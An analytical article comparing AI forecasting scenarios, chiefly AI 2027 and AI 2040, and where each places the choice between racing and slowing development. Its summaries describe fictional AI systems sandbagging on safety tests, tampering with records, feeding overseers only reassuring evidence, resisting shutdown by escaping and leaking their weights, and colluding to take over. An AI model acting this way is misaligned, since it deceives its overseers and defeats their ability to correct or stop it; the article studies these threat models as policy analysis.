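# Where AI scenarios place the fork between racing and slowing down

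## What a branch point is and what counts as slowing down

Scenarios about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe how the technology might develop over the coming years and what companies and governments might do about it. Many lead up to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. In many of them, developers and governments reach a point where they either keep racing to be first or slow down. Forecasters, think tanks and government offices have published several such scenarios since 2025, and the point differs between them. It may be one company's decision, a treaty between states or the shock after an accident. Some scenarios have no such point because the change comes gradually. The location of the point matters to anyone who reads scenarios for guidance because it implies when a slowdown would be possible and who could bring it about.

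### Where the idea comes from

The word "scenario" entered policy work from the film industry. *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011) credits the borrowing to Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force. Kahn had become notorious for thinking through how nuclear wars might unfold. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events", which *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) calls probably the most accepted early definition.

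Kahn and Wiener tied the sequence to causes and to decisions. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, which Toffler's *The Futurists* (1972) credits to their book, has the analyst work through events that could plausibly lead to the situation he or she has in mind. The analyst gets a feeling for "branching points dependent upon critical choices" and can then explore the branches more or less systematically. In AI scenarios, a branch point, or fork, is the point after which the race and the slowdown diverge. Kahn and Wiener's phrase adds the condition that the branching depends on a choice, so some person or body must have been able to choose otherwise. A story in which AI progress just happens to be fast in one world and slow in another therefore has no fork.

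Kahn and Wiener valued scenarios because writing a story forces the author to deal with details that an abstract argument can skip, and because invented case histories can partly make up for a shortage of real ones. The second reason applies with some force to superintelligence, which has no case histories. Kahn and Wiener did not mean scenarios as predictions, and *The Use of Scenarios* acknowledges that they dramatise the possibilities they focus on but may do little or nothing for the others. A scenario with one vivid fork therefore makes that choice easy to think about, but may leave the reader with no view on whether earlier or later choices would have served as well.

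Decisions stopped being central to scenarios when business planners took up the method. According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (2014), Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at Royal Dutch Shell changed the meaning of "scenario" in the 1970s to an alternative future state, whatever the steps that led there. The field's vocabulary reflects this change. Spaniol and Rowland collected 77 definitions of "scenario" and counted the words in them. "Future" came first with 85 uses, and terms for outside events and conditions were common, but neither "decision" nor "choice" was among the 26 most frequent terms. Their sample leans towards the school of planning that grew up around Shell, so the count is better evidence about corporate practice than about scenario writing in general, but it does show that a scenario can be taken seriously without containing a fork.

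### Three ways to build a set

Spaniol and Rowland also found that scenarios normally come in sets, prepared as meaningful alternatives to one another. A scenario set is two or more futures presented together so that readers can compare them. Writers on AI have built such sets in three ways.

A branch point can be the place where a timeline splits. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit, follows a single story to a point in 2027 when a fictional company must either press on or go back to a less capable model. It then gives a race ending and a slowdown ending. As in an experiment, the two share everything before the fork, so readers naturally attribute the difference between them to the choice. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because everything after the fork is also invented. Another writer could start from the same fork and describe a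 race that ends well or a slowdown that fails.

Other scenario sets describe worlds that differ from the start, so they don't need a moment at which somebody chooses between them. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began with nine yes-or-no statements, such as that AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, which allow 512 combinations. It discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into a few types. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five finished scenarios. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also offers five futures, so that policymakers can test their assumptions against each. A two-by-two matrix is a simpler method related to the Centre's, in which two uncertain factors form the axes and each quarter of the grid is a world.

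Kahn himself moved in this direction when he looked further ahead. In an essay for *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), he and Wiener projected long-term trends into a "standard world" and then described variations on it. Hughes suggests this is because analysts looking several decades ahead don't know who the actors will be, so they can't derive outcomes from those actors' moves and counter-moves. Forks are easiest to use in scenarios that cover a short period and involve few actors.

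The remaining way is to recommend one path and compare it with named alternatives. In a related technique that energy researchers call backcasting, the author defines a desirable future and then works out what would have to happen to reach it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which appeared in July 2026, follows a recommended "Plan A" in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario claims only that this plan is plausible enough to aim for, not that it will happen. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* lists the alternatives as Plans B, C, D and S. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who introduce an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the most likely of these alternatives as ranging from good to disastrous. A fork in this kind of scenario has to be read differently from one in a forecast, because it marks where the writers want governments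 to act, which may be far from where they expect governments to act.

### Racing, lead and computing power

Developers race when each fears coming second more than it fears the risks of haste. The Centre for Future Generations says each has an incentive to push forward whatever the risk to everyone, and that a binding framework would therefore have to be global. States also have military reasons to race, because a country with superintelligence might be able to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent, for example by greatly improving its own missile defences or hacking into military sites. Whether slowing down seems too risky then depends on how fast AI can improve itself, how far ahead the leader is, and who has the machines.

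An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that results when AI systems do most of the research that improves AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next. *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, estimates this effect with a "multiplier", the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. The multiplier is 4 once AI surpasses human programmers, 25 once it surpasses human AI researchers, and 2,000 at superintelligence. At 25, a year's research at the human pace takes about two weeks. These figures are estimates about systems that did not exist when the scenario was written, and much of the drama in such scenarios depends on them. The Centre for Future Generations sets a much lower threshold for automated research, a factor of 3, and counts it as reached even if nobody uses the ability. This matters for where a scenario places its fork, because somebody still has to decide to use the AI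 to develop its successors.

Lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in capability. In *AI 2027* China trails by only a few months; the Centre calls a developer a clear front-runner when it is at least a year ahead of its competitors. The size of the lead limits how long the front-runner can pause and still stay ahead. If it is three months ahead and stops for two, one month remains, provided that the rival keeps its pace and does not steal the leader's model. A longer lead gives the front-runner more time to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems share their developers' goals, and the Centre adds that it makes intervention easier for governments. When the lead is only a few months, the same pause can therefore look reckless to one decision-maker and like a sensible precaution to another, depending on what each believes about the rival.

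Computing power, or compute, means the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models. Developers measure the compute used to train a model in FLOP, or arithmetical operations. The Centre, for example, sets its threshold for powerful open models at 10^27 FLOP. Once AI does the research, developers can add researchers by adding chips instead of hiring staff. Compute is useful for enforcing a slowdown because chips and data centres are physical, so inspectors can count them, unlike ideas and software. It is also a rough measure of who can compete. In *AI 2027*, China concentrates its chips in one enormous site and still has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, roughly as much as a single leading American laboratory.

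### Five things that go by the name of slowdown

A slowdown is any fall, intended or not, in the pace of developing frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. A pause is the narrower case of deliberately stopping a named activity for a fixed or open-ended period. Writers often mix up the two. Axios' *First look* (2026) presented Plan A as a proposal to slow the research timeline, while Semafor described it as a temporary pause of frontier research. Someone who read only one of these accounts could misunderstand what would stop. At least five different events are called slowdowns, and they affect different parts of the work.

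A developer can stop a training run, the long computation in which a new model learns from data. This delays the next model but leaves existing ones in use. Some companies have published safety thresholds that should, in theory, require them to stop training if they lack adequate safeguards. In material from April 2025 or earlier, the Centre for Future Generations left open whether a company that crossed its own threshold would find a way to continue anyway.

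Withholding a release keeps a finished model from customers, which protects the public from misuse but may not slow research at all. Limiting internal use keeps the developer's own staff and automated researchers from using its most capable model. Of the measures a company can take alone, this one affects an intelligence explosion most directly and is the hardest for outsiders to see.

A treaty can cap capability. The Centre's working definition of such a treaty is a binding framework among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, that restricts models above a certain threshold of compute, risk or capability. The restriction may be total or may exempt designated international companies. If companies are exempt, development above the cap continues under a different owner, perhaps at a different speed.

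Finally, progress can slow for lack of money or chips. A global recession could cut off investment, and a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could cut off supplies of advanced chips. In these cases nobody has decided to be careful, and the race may even become fiercer. The Centre expects that a disruption in Taiwan could slow the growth of computing power while making a US–China arms race more likely.

Suppose a company trains a model and finds that it is very good at breaking into computer networks. The company cancels the public launch, and newspapers report a slowdown. Inside the company, engineers use the model every day to design its successor, whose training run starts on schedule, and the chips that would have served customers are now free for research. Only the release has slowed, and overall progress may have sped up. The label "slowdown" also fits imperfectly in the slowdown ending of *AI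 2027*, where the company gives up its most capable model for a safer design but gains computing power because the US government merges the country's leading projects.

### Five questions that locate a fork

The following questions allow a comparison between scenario sets that differ in form.

1. Who decides?
2. What triggers the choice?
3. When does the choice fall, relative to what AI can do by then?
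4. What must still go right afterwards?
5. Can the deciders reverse it?

The first question covers who the deciders are and what their interests are. In *AI 2027*, company leaders and defence officials make the choice, and they stand to lose power if they slow down. A parliament or a pair of governments would have different incentives. A trigger is the event or evidence that puts the choice before the deciders. It can be an accident that everyone sees or an ambiguous laboratory result that only insiders know about. In the second case, the public may never learn that there was a choice.

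Two scenarios can place the fork in the same year and still describe quite different decisions, because the effect of a pause depends more on how capable AI is at the time than on the date. While people still do the research, a month's pause gives up a month of progress. Once AI has made research 25 times faster, the same pause gives up about two years of progress at the human pace, so both the safety gained and the ground lost to a rival could be far greater.

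The fourth question helps avoid attributing the whole outcome to the fork. Politicians, activists, academics and business people wrote South Africa's Mont Fleur scenarios together in 1992, during the transition from apartheid. Hughes reports that three of the four stories ended badly because of political or economic failures. The successful one required both an inclusive political settlement and, afterward, cautious and sustainable economic policies. Similarly, a slowdown in AI development gives people more time, but the outcome still depends on how they use it.

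Some kinds of slowdown are easier to reverse than others. A company can put a withheld model on sale next month, but it cannot take back a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) for anyone to copy. In his work on nuclear crises, Kahn described reversible choices as a ladder of escalation, with thresholds between its stages, that governments could climb down as well as up. Hughes points out that the ladder assumes rational players on both sides, and Kahn conceded that governments and war planners might not see the rungs as he did.

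## One committee vote: the fork in AI 2027

The fork in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a ten-person committee's vote in October 2027 on whether the leading American AI company may keep using its most capable system for its own research. The scenario has an ending for each result, and the margin is 6–4 in both, so two members changing sides would switch the ending. If the committee votes to continue, an AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030. If it votes to slow down, the United States and China agree on a peace treaty in the summer of 2028, and people, or at least a small group of them, keep control of the most powerful systems.

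### From a memo to a vote

In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain has a Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, a system that does AI research better than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more chips) every week. Agent-4 is also misaligned. OpenBrain trained it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and could check its honesty only in narrow areas, so elsewhere the training rewarded seeming honest as much as being honest. In the story, Agent-4 intends to design a successor that will serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain.

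The narrator tells readers this, but OpenBrain's staff have only a handful of odd results. Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when researchers interfere with its workings, as if it had been holding back. Monitoring tools keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover. Each result has an innocent explanation, because the tools raise false alarms and a system that works on AI safety has to think about such subjects. The researchers set out their concerns in an internal memo, and the safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4, bring back its predecessor and use that model to build a more transparent one. The leadership shows interest but keeps Agent-4 running.

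Kokotajlo and colleagues could have put the fork here, or earlier. In July, OpenBrain's American competitors push for rules that would slow it down, but the company already has the President's support. In August, China approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success. Each time, someone with more power rejects a proposed slowdown. Because the story doesn't branch at these points, readers may not notice that they are choices.

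In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, a fifth of Americans call AI the country's most important problem, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, joined by China, India, Israel and Russia. The White House, already nervous about the speed of progress and one private company's growing power, expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee made up of company leaders and several government employees. The leak adds no evidence about Agent-4, but government employees now help weigh the existing evidence, whereas before October the executives could turn the safety team down in private.

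The worried researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on a system that may be working against it, and that trusting it further carries a serious chance of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They think a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government either sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and they consider both far-fetched.

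This argument depends largely on the two-month figure. At OpenBrain's speed, a two-month stop would mean losing more than eight years of algorithmic research at the human pace. The argument also depends on a treaty looking impossible, which is partly a result of earlier decisions. According to *AI 2027*, American diplomats considered in August how the two countries might halt research together and check on each other, but officials preferred to extend their own lead. If they had started talks then, the committee might have had a better option in October than stopping alone.

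The chief executive pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise, in which Agent-4 would get more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed, so no committee member has to vote for an openly reckless option. In the race ending, OpenBrain announces extra safeguards and makes some quick fixes. The warning signs go away, but Agent-4 is as misaligned as before.

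By November Agent-4 has produced Agent-5, which ensures the committee sees only reassuring evidence. China, now three months behind, fears both American power and its own experts' arguments that the systems are misaligned, and it offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. Most of the American public favours talks, but the President refuses because the United States is winning. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future, so even in the race branch the committee's vote is not the last chance to slow down. Later chances are harder to take because Agent-5 is by then advising the people who would have to act.

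### How the team wrote the two endings

The team reached the two endings in different ways, so the matching votes don't mean that it considered them equally likely. It wrote the race ending first, without a particular outcome in mind. It worked one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and scrapped the draft and started over many times. It drew on trend data, expert feedback and about 25 tabletop exercises. The team then went back to the branching point and wrote a more hopeful alternative, which also took several attempts. In the scenario's notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland say this was harder because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult position.

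*AI 2027* presents the slowdown ending as the course that the team thought most likely to leave humans in control from that position, not as what would most likely happen if the committee voted to slow down. Suppose, for illustration, that nine out of ten slowdowns starting from October 2027 ended badly. The team could still have written the same ending as its best account of how the tenth might go. Because the race ending is a forecast and the slowdown ending is a best case, comparing them doesn't show how much safety the two changed votes would add.

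The team also warns that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. It thinks slowing down is the better choice at the fork but does not endorse many of the decisions people make afterwards in either branch. It promised separate policy proposals, which *AI 2040* provided in 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that some writers mix prediction with recommendation, hoping to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. They reject this approach for *AI 2027* and hope the events it depicts never happen.

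### What the slowdown still needs after the vote

After the vote, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first and only cuts off the shared memory its copies use to coordinate. The company's leaders want proof before they shut the system down, so they bring in several dozen outside specialists, which multiplies the project's alignment expertise by five. The enlarged team questions isolated copies of Agent-4 until their stories contradict one another. It concludes that the system has been hiding discoveries about how AI models work so that it could use them to secure its successor's loyalty. This persuades the leaders. If the copies had lied more consistently, the committee would still have had only suspicions, and four of its members had wanted to carry on from the start.

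OpenBrain then needs a replacement that is safer and still good enough to compete. Safer-1 reasons in readable English, so people can follow what it is planning, but it is still misaligned and much weaker, speeding up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. OpenBrain builds it with Agent-4's help because unassisted humans can no longer keep up with the field. The company does not have an aligned model, Safer-2, until January 2028, after hundreds of researchers join the project and find a training method that works. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe alignment at that date as a young science with no settled methods, so a solution within three months of the vote is a generous assumption.

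The figures for research speed-up show how long the slowdown lasts.

| Date in the slowdown ending | OpenBrain's system | Speed-up at OpenBrain | Speed-up at DeepCent |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10x | not given |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25x | 10x |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | about 50x | not given |
| October 2027, before the shutdown | Agent-4 | 70x | not given |
| October 2027, after the shutdown | Safer-1 | 20x | not given |
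| February 2028 | Safer-3 | 200x | 150x |

At 20x, OpenBrain is back to a speed it first reached in the summer of 2027. By February it is working almost three times as fast as it did before the shutdown. The slowdown in this ending lasts about four months.

The dip erases OpenBrain's lead, and by December DeepCent has systems of similar ability. To regain the lead, the President invokes the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry for national defence. He effectively shuts down the AI projects of the five American companies that trail OpenBrain and has them sell it most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. The country has about 70%, but the remainder is scattered or tied up in critical uses. The merger depends on the goodwill of the five companies, which accept token payments, file no lawsuits and take seats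 in the merged project. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that it would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies resisted.

Some members of the merged leadership fantasise about secretly training the AI to obey them alone, which would give them control of the world. They hold back, partly because they fear that their allies or the AI would betray them, and partly because the new models' readable reasoning would make a hidden loyalty easier to detect.

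In December 2027 the branch nearly ends in war. OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power, and the Chinese government fears that the United States will soon be too far ahead to catch. China wants both countries to slow down and considers fighting if the United States refuses. Diplomats discuss a joint halt, a shared research project and an international inspectorate. Engineers on both sides have been developing ways to verify an agreement, but neither government trusts these methods to expose cheating, and neither wants to look as if it has given in. The negotiations fail. China does not attack, although nothing in the stalemate prevents it from doing so.

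Two months later the American government is racing again. Safer-3 sets out the President's options, including a compromise with China, and after consulting the Oversight Committee he chooses to pursue outright victory. In April OpenBrain builds a superintelligence, Safer-4, relying on safety arguments that AI systems mostly wrote. Some of the staff beg for more time but don't get it because DeepCent is close behind, an argument the committee had rejected by two votes in October.

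The race continues until July 2028. After a June summit produces no agreement, DeepCent's latest system, which is misaligned, privately offers Safer-4 a deal that works against China's interests. The two systems divide future resources and design a common successor, Consensus-1, to enforce a treaty. Safer-4 truthfully reports all of this to the White House. The two countries then spend several months replacing their chips with ones that can run only treaty-compliant AI.

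Almost the same treaty appears in the race ending, a year later and with an enforcer of the same name. There it is a sham, because the American AI is misaligned too and both countries' AIs want humans out of the way. The treaties differ in whether OpenBrain solved alignment in the meantime. The vote to slow down gives the company three months to try, and if it had failed, the slowdown branch could also have ended in a sham treaty. The good ending as written requires the vote, but it also requires the proof, the workable replacement, cooperative rivals, restraint from the new leadership and China's decision not to start a war. Even if each of these were likely on its own, the combination might not be.

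### The objection that the slowdown ending needs luck

Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, has objected that the slowdown ending relies on unlikely luck. The scenario's own notes give the objection considerable support. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch a system as capable as Agent-4 scheming, and they are unsure how much effort or expertise the leading company would put into looking. The story needs this luck even to reach the fork, because warning signs must appear and somebody must recognise them. Otherwise there is no memo to leak and no reason to call a vote on Agent-4, and OpenBrain races on without facing a decision.

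After the vote, OpenBrain is lucky again when Agent-4 lets the company switch it off in October, even though by September it handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity and much of its daily business. Kokotajlo has since admitted that this is a flaw. In a comment on a later AI Futures Project scenario, he writes that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" and that realistically it would probably find some way to resist, perhaps by escaping from its data centre. The original notes justify leaving out an escape on the grounds that a system its developers trust can expect more power if it stays, and would lose that trust if someone later discovered an escape. That is a fair reason for Agent-4 to stay in September, but a much weaker one once the committee has voted and the company is collecting evidence against Agent-4.

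If the slowdown ending is read as a forecast, the objection looks right, though the team never offered the ending as one. The objection does little to justify the vote to race. If a good outcome takes luck even with three extra months of alignment work, it would presumably take more luck without them. The mistake is to read the fork as a choice between disaster and safety, because a vote to slow down may only improve poor odds.

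### Close rivals and a system that resists

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, by Steven Veld and co-authors (January 2026), drops two of AI 2027's assumptions. OpenBrain no longer dominates the American industry, because two competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind it at the start of 2027. Veld considers this closer to the real state of the industry. Agent-4 also makes plans in case OpenBrain tries to shut it down.

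With rivals so close, a committee at one company can no longer slow the country's progress. If OpenBrain stopped, NeuroMorph and Elaris could overtake it within weeks, and each company keeps going because it fears the others. In early summer, a NeuroMorph system removes a safety check while updating a hospital network's software, and four intensive-care patients die of overdoses. NeuroMorph withdraws the product and raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%, and Congress makes the companies submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing. Even so, NeuroMorph puts its next model to work internally without being sure it is aligned, because OpenBrain is pulling ahead.

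The choice therefore passes to the President, the one person with authority over all three companies. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks on 10 October, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other under the Department of Energy's supervision. Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records, so the results look ambiguous to human scientists. Officials still judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and late in October the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy. No committee votes on the order, and an Oversight Committee appears only in November.

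Competition makes this order easier to give in one respect, because the United States can turn to Elara-3, whereas the committee in the original story had only older and weaker models to fall back on. Veld generally expects a close contest to have mixed effects. Companies have less reason to spend on safety, but they also rush their products to market, which alerts the public and the government to what AI can do. More companies also means a wider variety of powerful models, which raises both the chance that at least one is aligned and the chance that at least one is not.

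Agent-4's resistance undermines the idea of a fork more than the competition does. Early in October, weeks before the President's order, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a complete copy of it and hides the evidence. DeepCent's own system becomes its ally. By the time the Chinese also decide to freeze Agent-4, it has already sent copies to commercial computers around the world, and in November it publishes its weights for anyone to download. More than a dozen governments refuse American inspections and begin to use it. The President's order therefore determines very little beyond what happens on OpenBrain's machines. To contain Agent-4, somebody would have had to act before the theft, perhaps when OpenBrain first gave the system a large part in the company's cybersecurity, but nobody in the government knew then that there was a decision to make.

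A real slowdown does come, but the President who ordered the October shutdown does not bring it about. In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States has just regained the lead and is tempted to carry on until Elara-3 advises its leaders to make a deal. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally then negotiate with Elara-3, much as the two superintelligences do in the earlier slowdown ending. Governments sign the resulting treaty while AI systems they cannot control are pointing weapons at them. Under the treaty, they shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2028 and ban AI research for most of the year, then replace the ban with a speed limit. OpenBrain's drop from 70x to 20x is slight by comparison.

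The outcome is weak evidence about either competition or resistance on its own, because Veld also assumes slightly easier alignment than in *AI 2027*, a somewhat more competent American government and more persuasive AI. Kokotajlo finds the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a world war might have broken out, but he takes the story seriously because similar things happen often in the team's exercises. In a note to the AI Futures Project scenario, Veld acknowledges that the treaty could just as plausibly have collapsed into an attempted AI takeover and a world war. He had the treaty hold largely because that branch was easier to model.

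## A deal between governments: AI 2040 and the treaty proposals

In *AI 2027* and in Veld's later story, the United States and China sign a treaty only after AI systems have become powerful enough to negotiate it for them. In *AI 2040*, by largely the same team as *AI 2027*, the two governments reach an agreement in 2029, before AI has taken over AI research, so people can still negotiate the terms and check that both sides keep them. The American president in *AI 2040* chooses a policy after two years of public argument and an election, whereas OpenBrain's committee votes within weeks of a leaked memo. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A, the recommended course, as essentially an arms control deal that lets each country take time over safety without fearing that the other will race ahead.

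### From a weak law to a presidential choice

In Hamamoto's summary of the scenario, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that changes little. By 2028 the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario and introduces it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), attributes the change of mood in Washington to several "Mythos moments", alarms like the one over Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026. Officials conclude that they are losing control of events. Their analysts still insist that if the United States slowed down alone, China would carry on and gain a dangerous advantage.

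The trigger is therefore a build-up of public alarms, with no leak needed, and a newly elected president decides how to respond. In the branch where the race continues, AI fully automates coding in early 2030 and reaches superintelligence in early 2031, slightly later than the 2030 given in the project's launch post. A president who takes office in January 2029 has about a year before the first milestone and two before the second. That is more time than *AI 2027* allows, but arms control talks could easily take that long.

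### The five plans and their odds

The president can choose among five plans. The authors' odds for each plan come second-hand from Hamamoto, who took them from a supplement by Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's six authors. Each range covers the estimates of five of the six.

| Plan | What the United States does | Odds, as Hamamoto reports them |
|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | Agrees with China to slow down, with mutual inspection and public research | 3–15% |
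| B, sabotage | Attacks China's AI programme and spends the longer lead on safety | 8–15% |
| C, burn the lead | Relies on the leading company to spend part of its lead on safety | 10–20% (8–25% for a version with domestic regulation) |
| D, race | Lets companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources going to safety | 25–50% |
| S, shutdown | Seeks a worldwide halt to frontier development for at least a few years | no separate figure |

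80,000 Hours' page for the July interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, puts the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5–20%. The looser category may explain the higher range. The numbers are also unsettled, since Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan when he appeared on a podcast from Lawfare, a legal publication. On either range, the authors recommend a plan they don't expect to happen.

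Lifland also estimated how the plans would turn out if governments tried them from early 2029. Under Plan A, he estimates, about six years would pass between AI that automates coding and AI that could seize power, compared with one year in a race. The plan would raise the chance of avoiding such a takeover from 25% to 72%. He is confident that Plan A beats B, C and D but not in the precise figures, and his co-authors' estimates vary widely. For a race, Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 10%, while Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts it at 55%. Greenblatt also supports Plan A, but a president who believed his figure would have less reason to risk much for a fragile treaty.

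The plans diverge mainly over inspection. In Plan B, the president merges the leading American laboratories into one project and invites other countries to join a coalition. Those countries ask how they can check that the Americans are complying, but get no satisfying answer because the United States will not admit foreign inspectors. The rivalry moves from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president is under pressure either to hand control to AI systems or to escalate towards war. Plan C breaks down for the same reason. China insists on inspecting American data centres, the United States refuses, and the leading company's grudging pause ends when competitors catch up.

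From that point in Plan C, *AI 2040* refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and Plan D leads to the race ending. Read this way, the president has already passed up the deal by the time the committee votes in *AI 2027*.

### Why the two governments would sign

Alexander explains that the United States makes only good choices in the scenario, while all other countries behave naturally and try to thwart the Americans when it serves their own interests. The team therefore assumes a wise American government but has to argue that China would respond as it does in the scenario.

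It argues that Chinese leaders share the American worries that AI is moving too fast, is disrupting society and might threaten human survival. They are also losing the race, so a deal that enforces a tie would improve their position. Hamamoto adds that the Chinese leaders in the scenario fear what the United States might do to them if it reached superintelligence first.

This is a reasonable case for China to sign, but the tie that attracts China would require the United States to give up its lead. The American case for signing is that a lead of a few months cannot add much safety. The President in *AI 2027* refused a similar offer from China because his side was winning. The authors have therefore argued for China's signature, which seems easier to get, and assumed the American one.

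Readers have also had trouble telling hopes from forecasts. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts, calls the scenario an optimistic forecast that makes it hard to see which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses Ngo's criticism in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks any story that has to follow one path will have this problem. Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, has pointed readers to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. The line is clear in principle, since the authors recommend that governments carry out Plan A and predict what would follow if governments did.

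### What inspectors must be able to show

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to hold even if each expects the other to cheat. Inspectors have to establish where existing chips are, where new chips go and what data centres use them for.

New chips are the easiest to track. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. Auditors at those factories can check that chips go only to licensed customers. Most existing chips are in huge data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant supplies, and many of the rest can be traced through sales records.

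In Hamamoto's account, the first year's measures are deliberately crude. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip used as a common unit of computing power. Within a year, the two governments have accounted for every company holding more than about 2,800, or 0.001% of the world's AI compute. They can't trace about 1% of sales, mostly because of smuggling and scrapped chips, and satellite pictures help them find half of the missing chips. Meanwhile, all new training runs stop, though companies can keep running existing models for customers. Each side installs devices in the other's data centres to detect any training.

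By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the world's AI compute. Alexander says the two governments can locate 98.5% of existing chips. On the scenario's figures, 1% is still about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Alexander says the team calculates that China would need more than a decade to achieve an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage with a hidden 1.5%. *Additional research for Plan A* treats this as an open question on which many team members had different intuitions, so that estimate is less certain than the chip count.

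Research restarts in 2030 under an international body, the Consortium, which by then includes most of the world. The two governments set a ceiling on capability and raise it together until 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field and development pauses. Almost all AI research becomes public, so other companies and outside auditors can see how each frontier model is trained and warn of problems. The model weights stay secret because, as *AI 2040 transparency plan* explains, leaked weights would greatly speed up covert projects and make misuse easier.

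This regime slows research towards superintelligence, but the use of AI speeds up so much that the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone. According to Hamamoto, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls growth on that scale close to "science fantasy". Mowshowitz also finds the economic projections too optimistic but thinks the plan would still work with a much smaller boom. That seems right, since the inspections don't depend on growth.

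*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists a trade-off between transparency and security among the main difficulties of checking an AI agreement, since inspectors who see more could also steal more. Publishing research removes part of this difficulty because the published work is no longer secret. Publishing would also require a great deal of China. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A gives each country the other's strengths, with the United States acquiring China's ability to direct industry and China acquiring America's openness to independent audits. Counting chips partly answers this objection because inspectors don't need to believe what the Party tells them. But even with every reason to sign, China could still lack the institutions to disclose what its researchers are doing, especially where the work has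 military links.

*What Plan A Cannot Verify* credits the design with unusual rigour about anything that can be counted, but objects that people still have to interpret the evidence. They must decide whether a gap in the records is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project, and whether a company's argument that its model is safe is sound. The deal depends mostly on counts in its first year and more on safety arguments later, so disputes between the two governments could become harder to settle as the stakes rise.

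Cost is a smaller problem. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware for verification would cost under $10 billion and that verification would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Time could be more of a constraint. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, but the president in the scenario has only about a year before AI automates coding. If nobody has begun the work before 2029, the president may have to rely on the crude first-year measures for longer than planned.

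### If the deal collapses

A long pause is risky because companies keep building data centres during it. If the deal broke down and the race resumed, developers would have 10 or even 100 times as much compute as when they stopped. If the deal does collapse, Kokotajlo wants both countries to be roughly where they were before the agreement, which would require destroying the chips added since.

Under the proposed mechanism, called mutually assured compute destruction, each country builds its new data centres where the other could reach them, the Americans in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada. If the deal fell apart, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy them to keep the chips out of American hands. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. Switches that let the rival disable a data centre remotely could serve the same purpose. Either way,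 a country that broke the agreement would lose the compute it needed to exploit the breach, ideally without any deaths.

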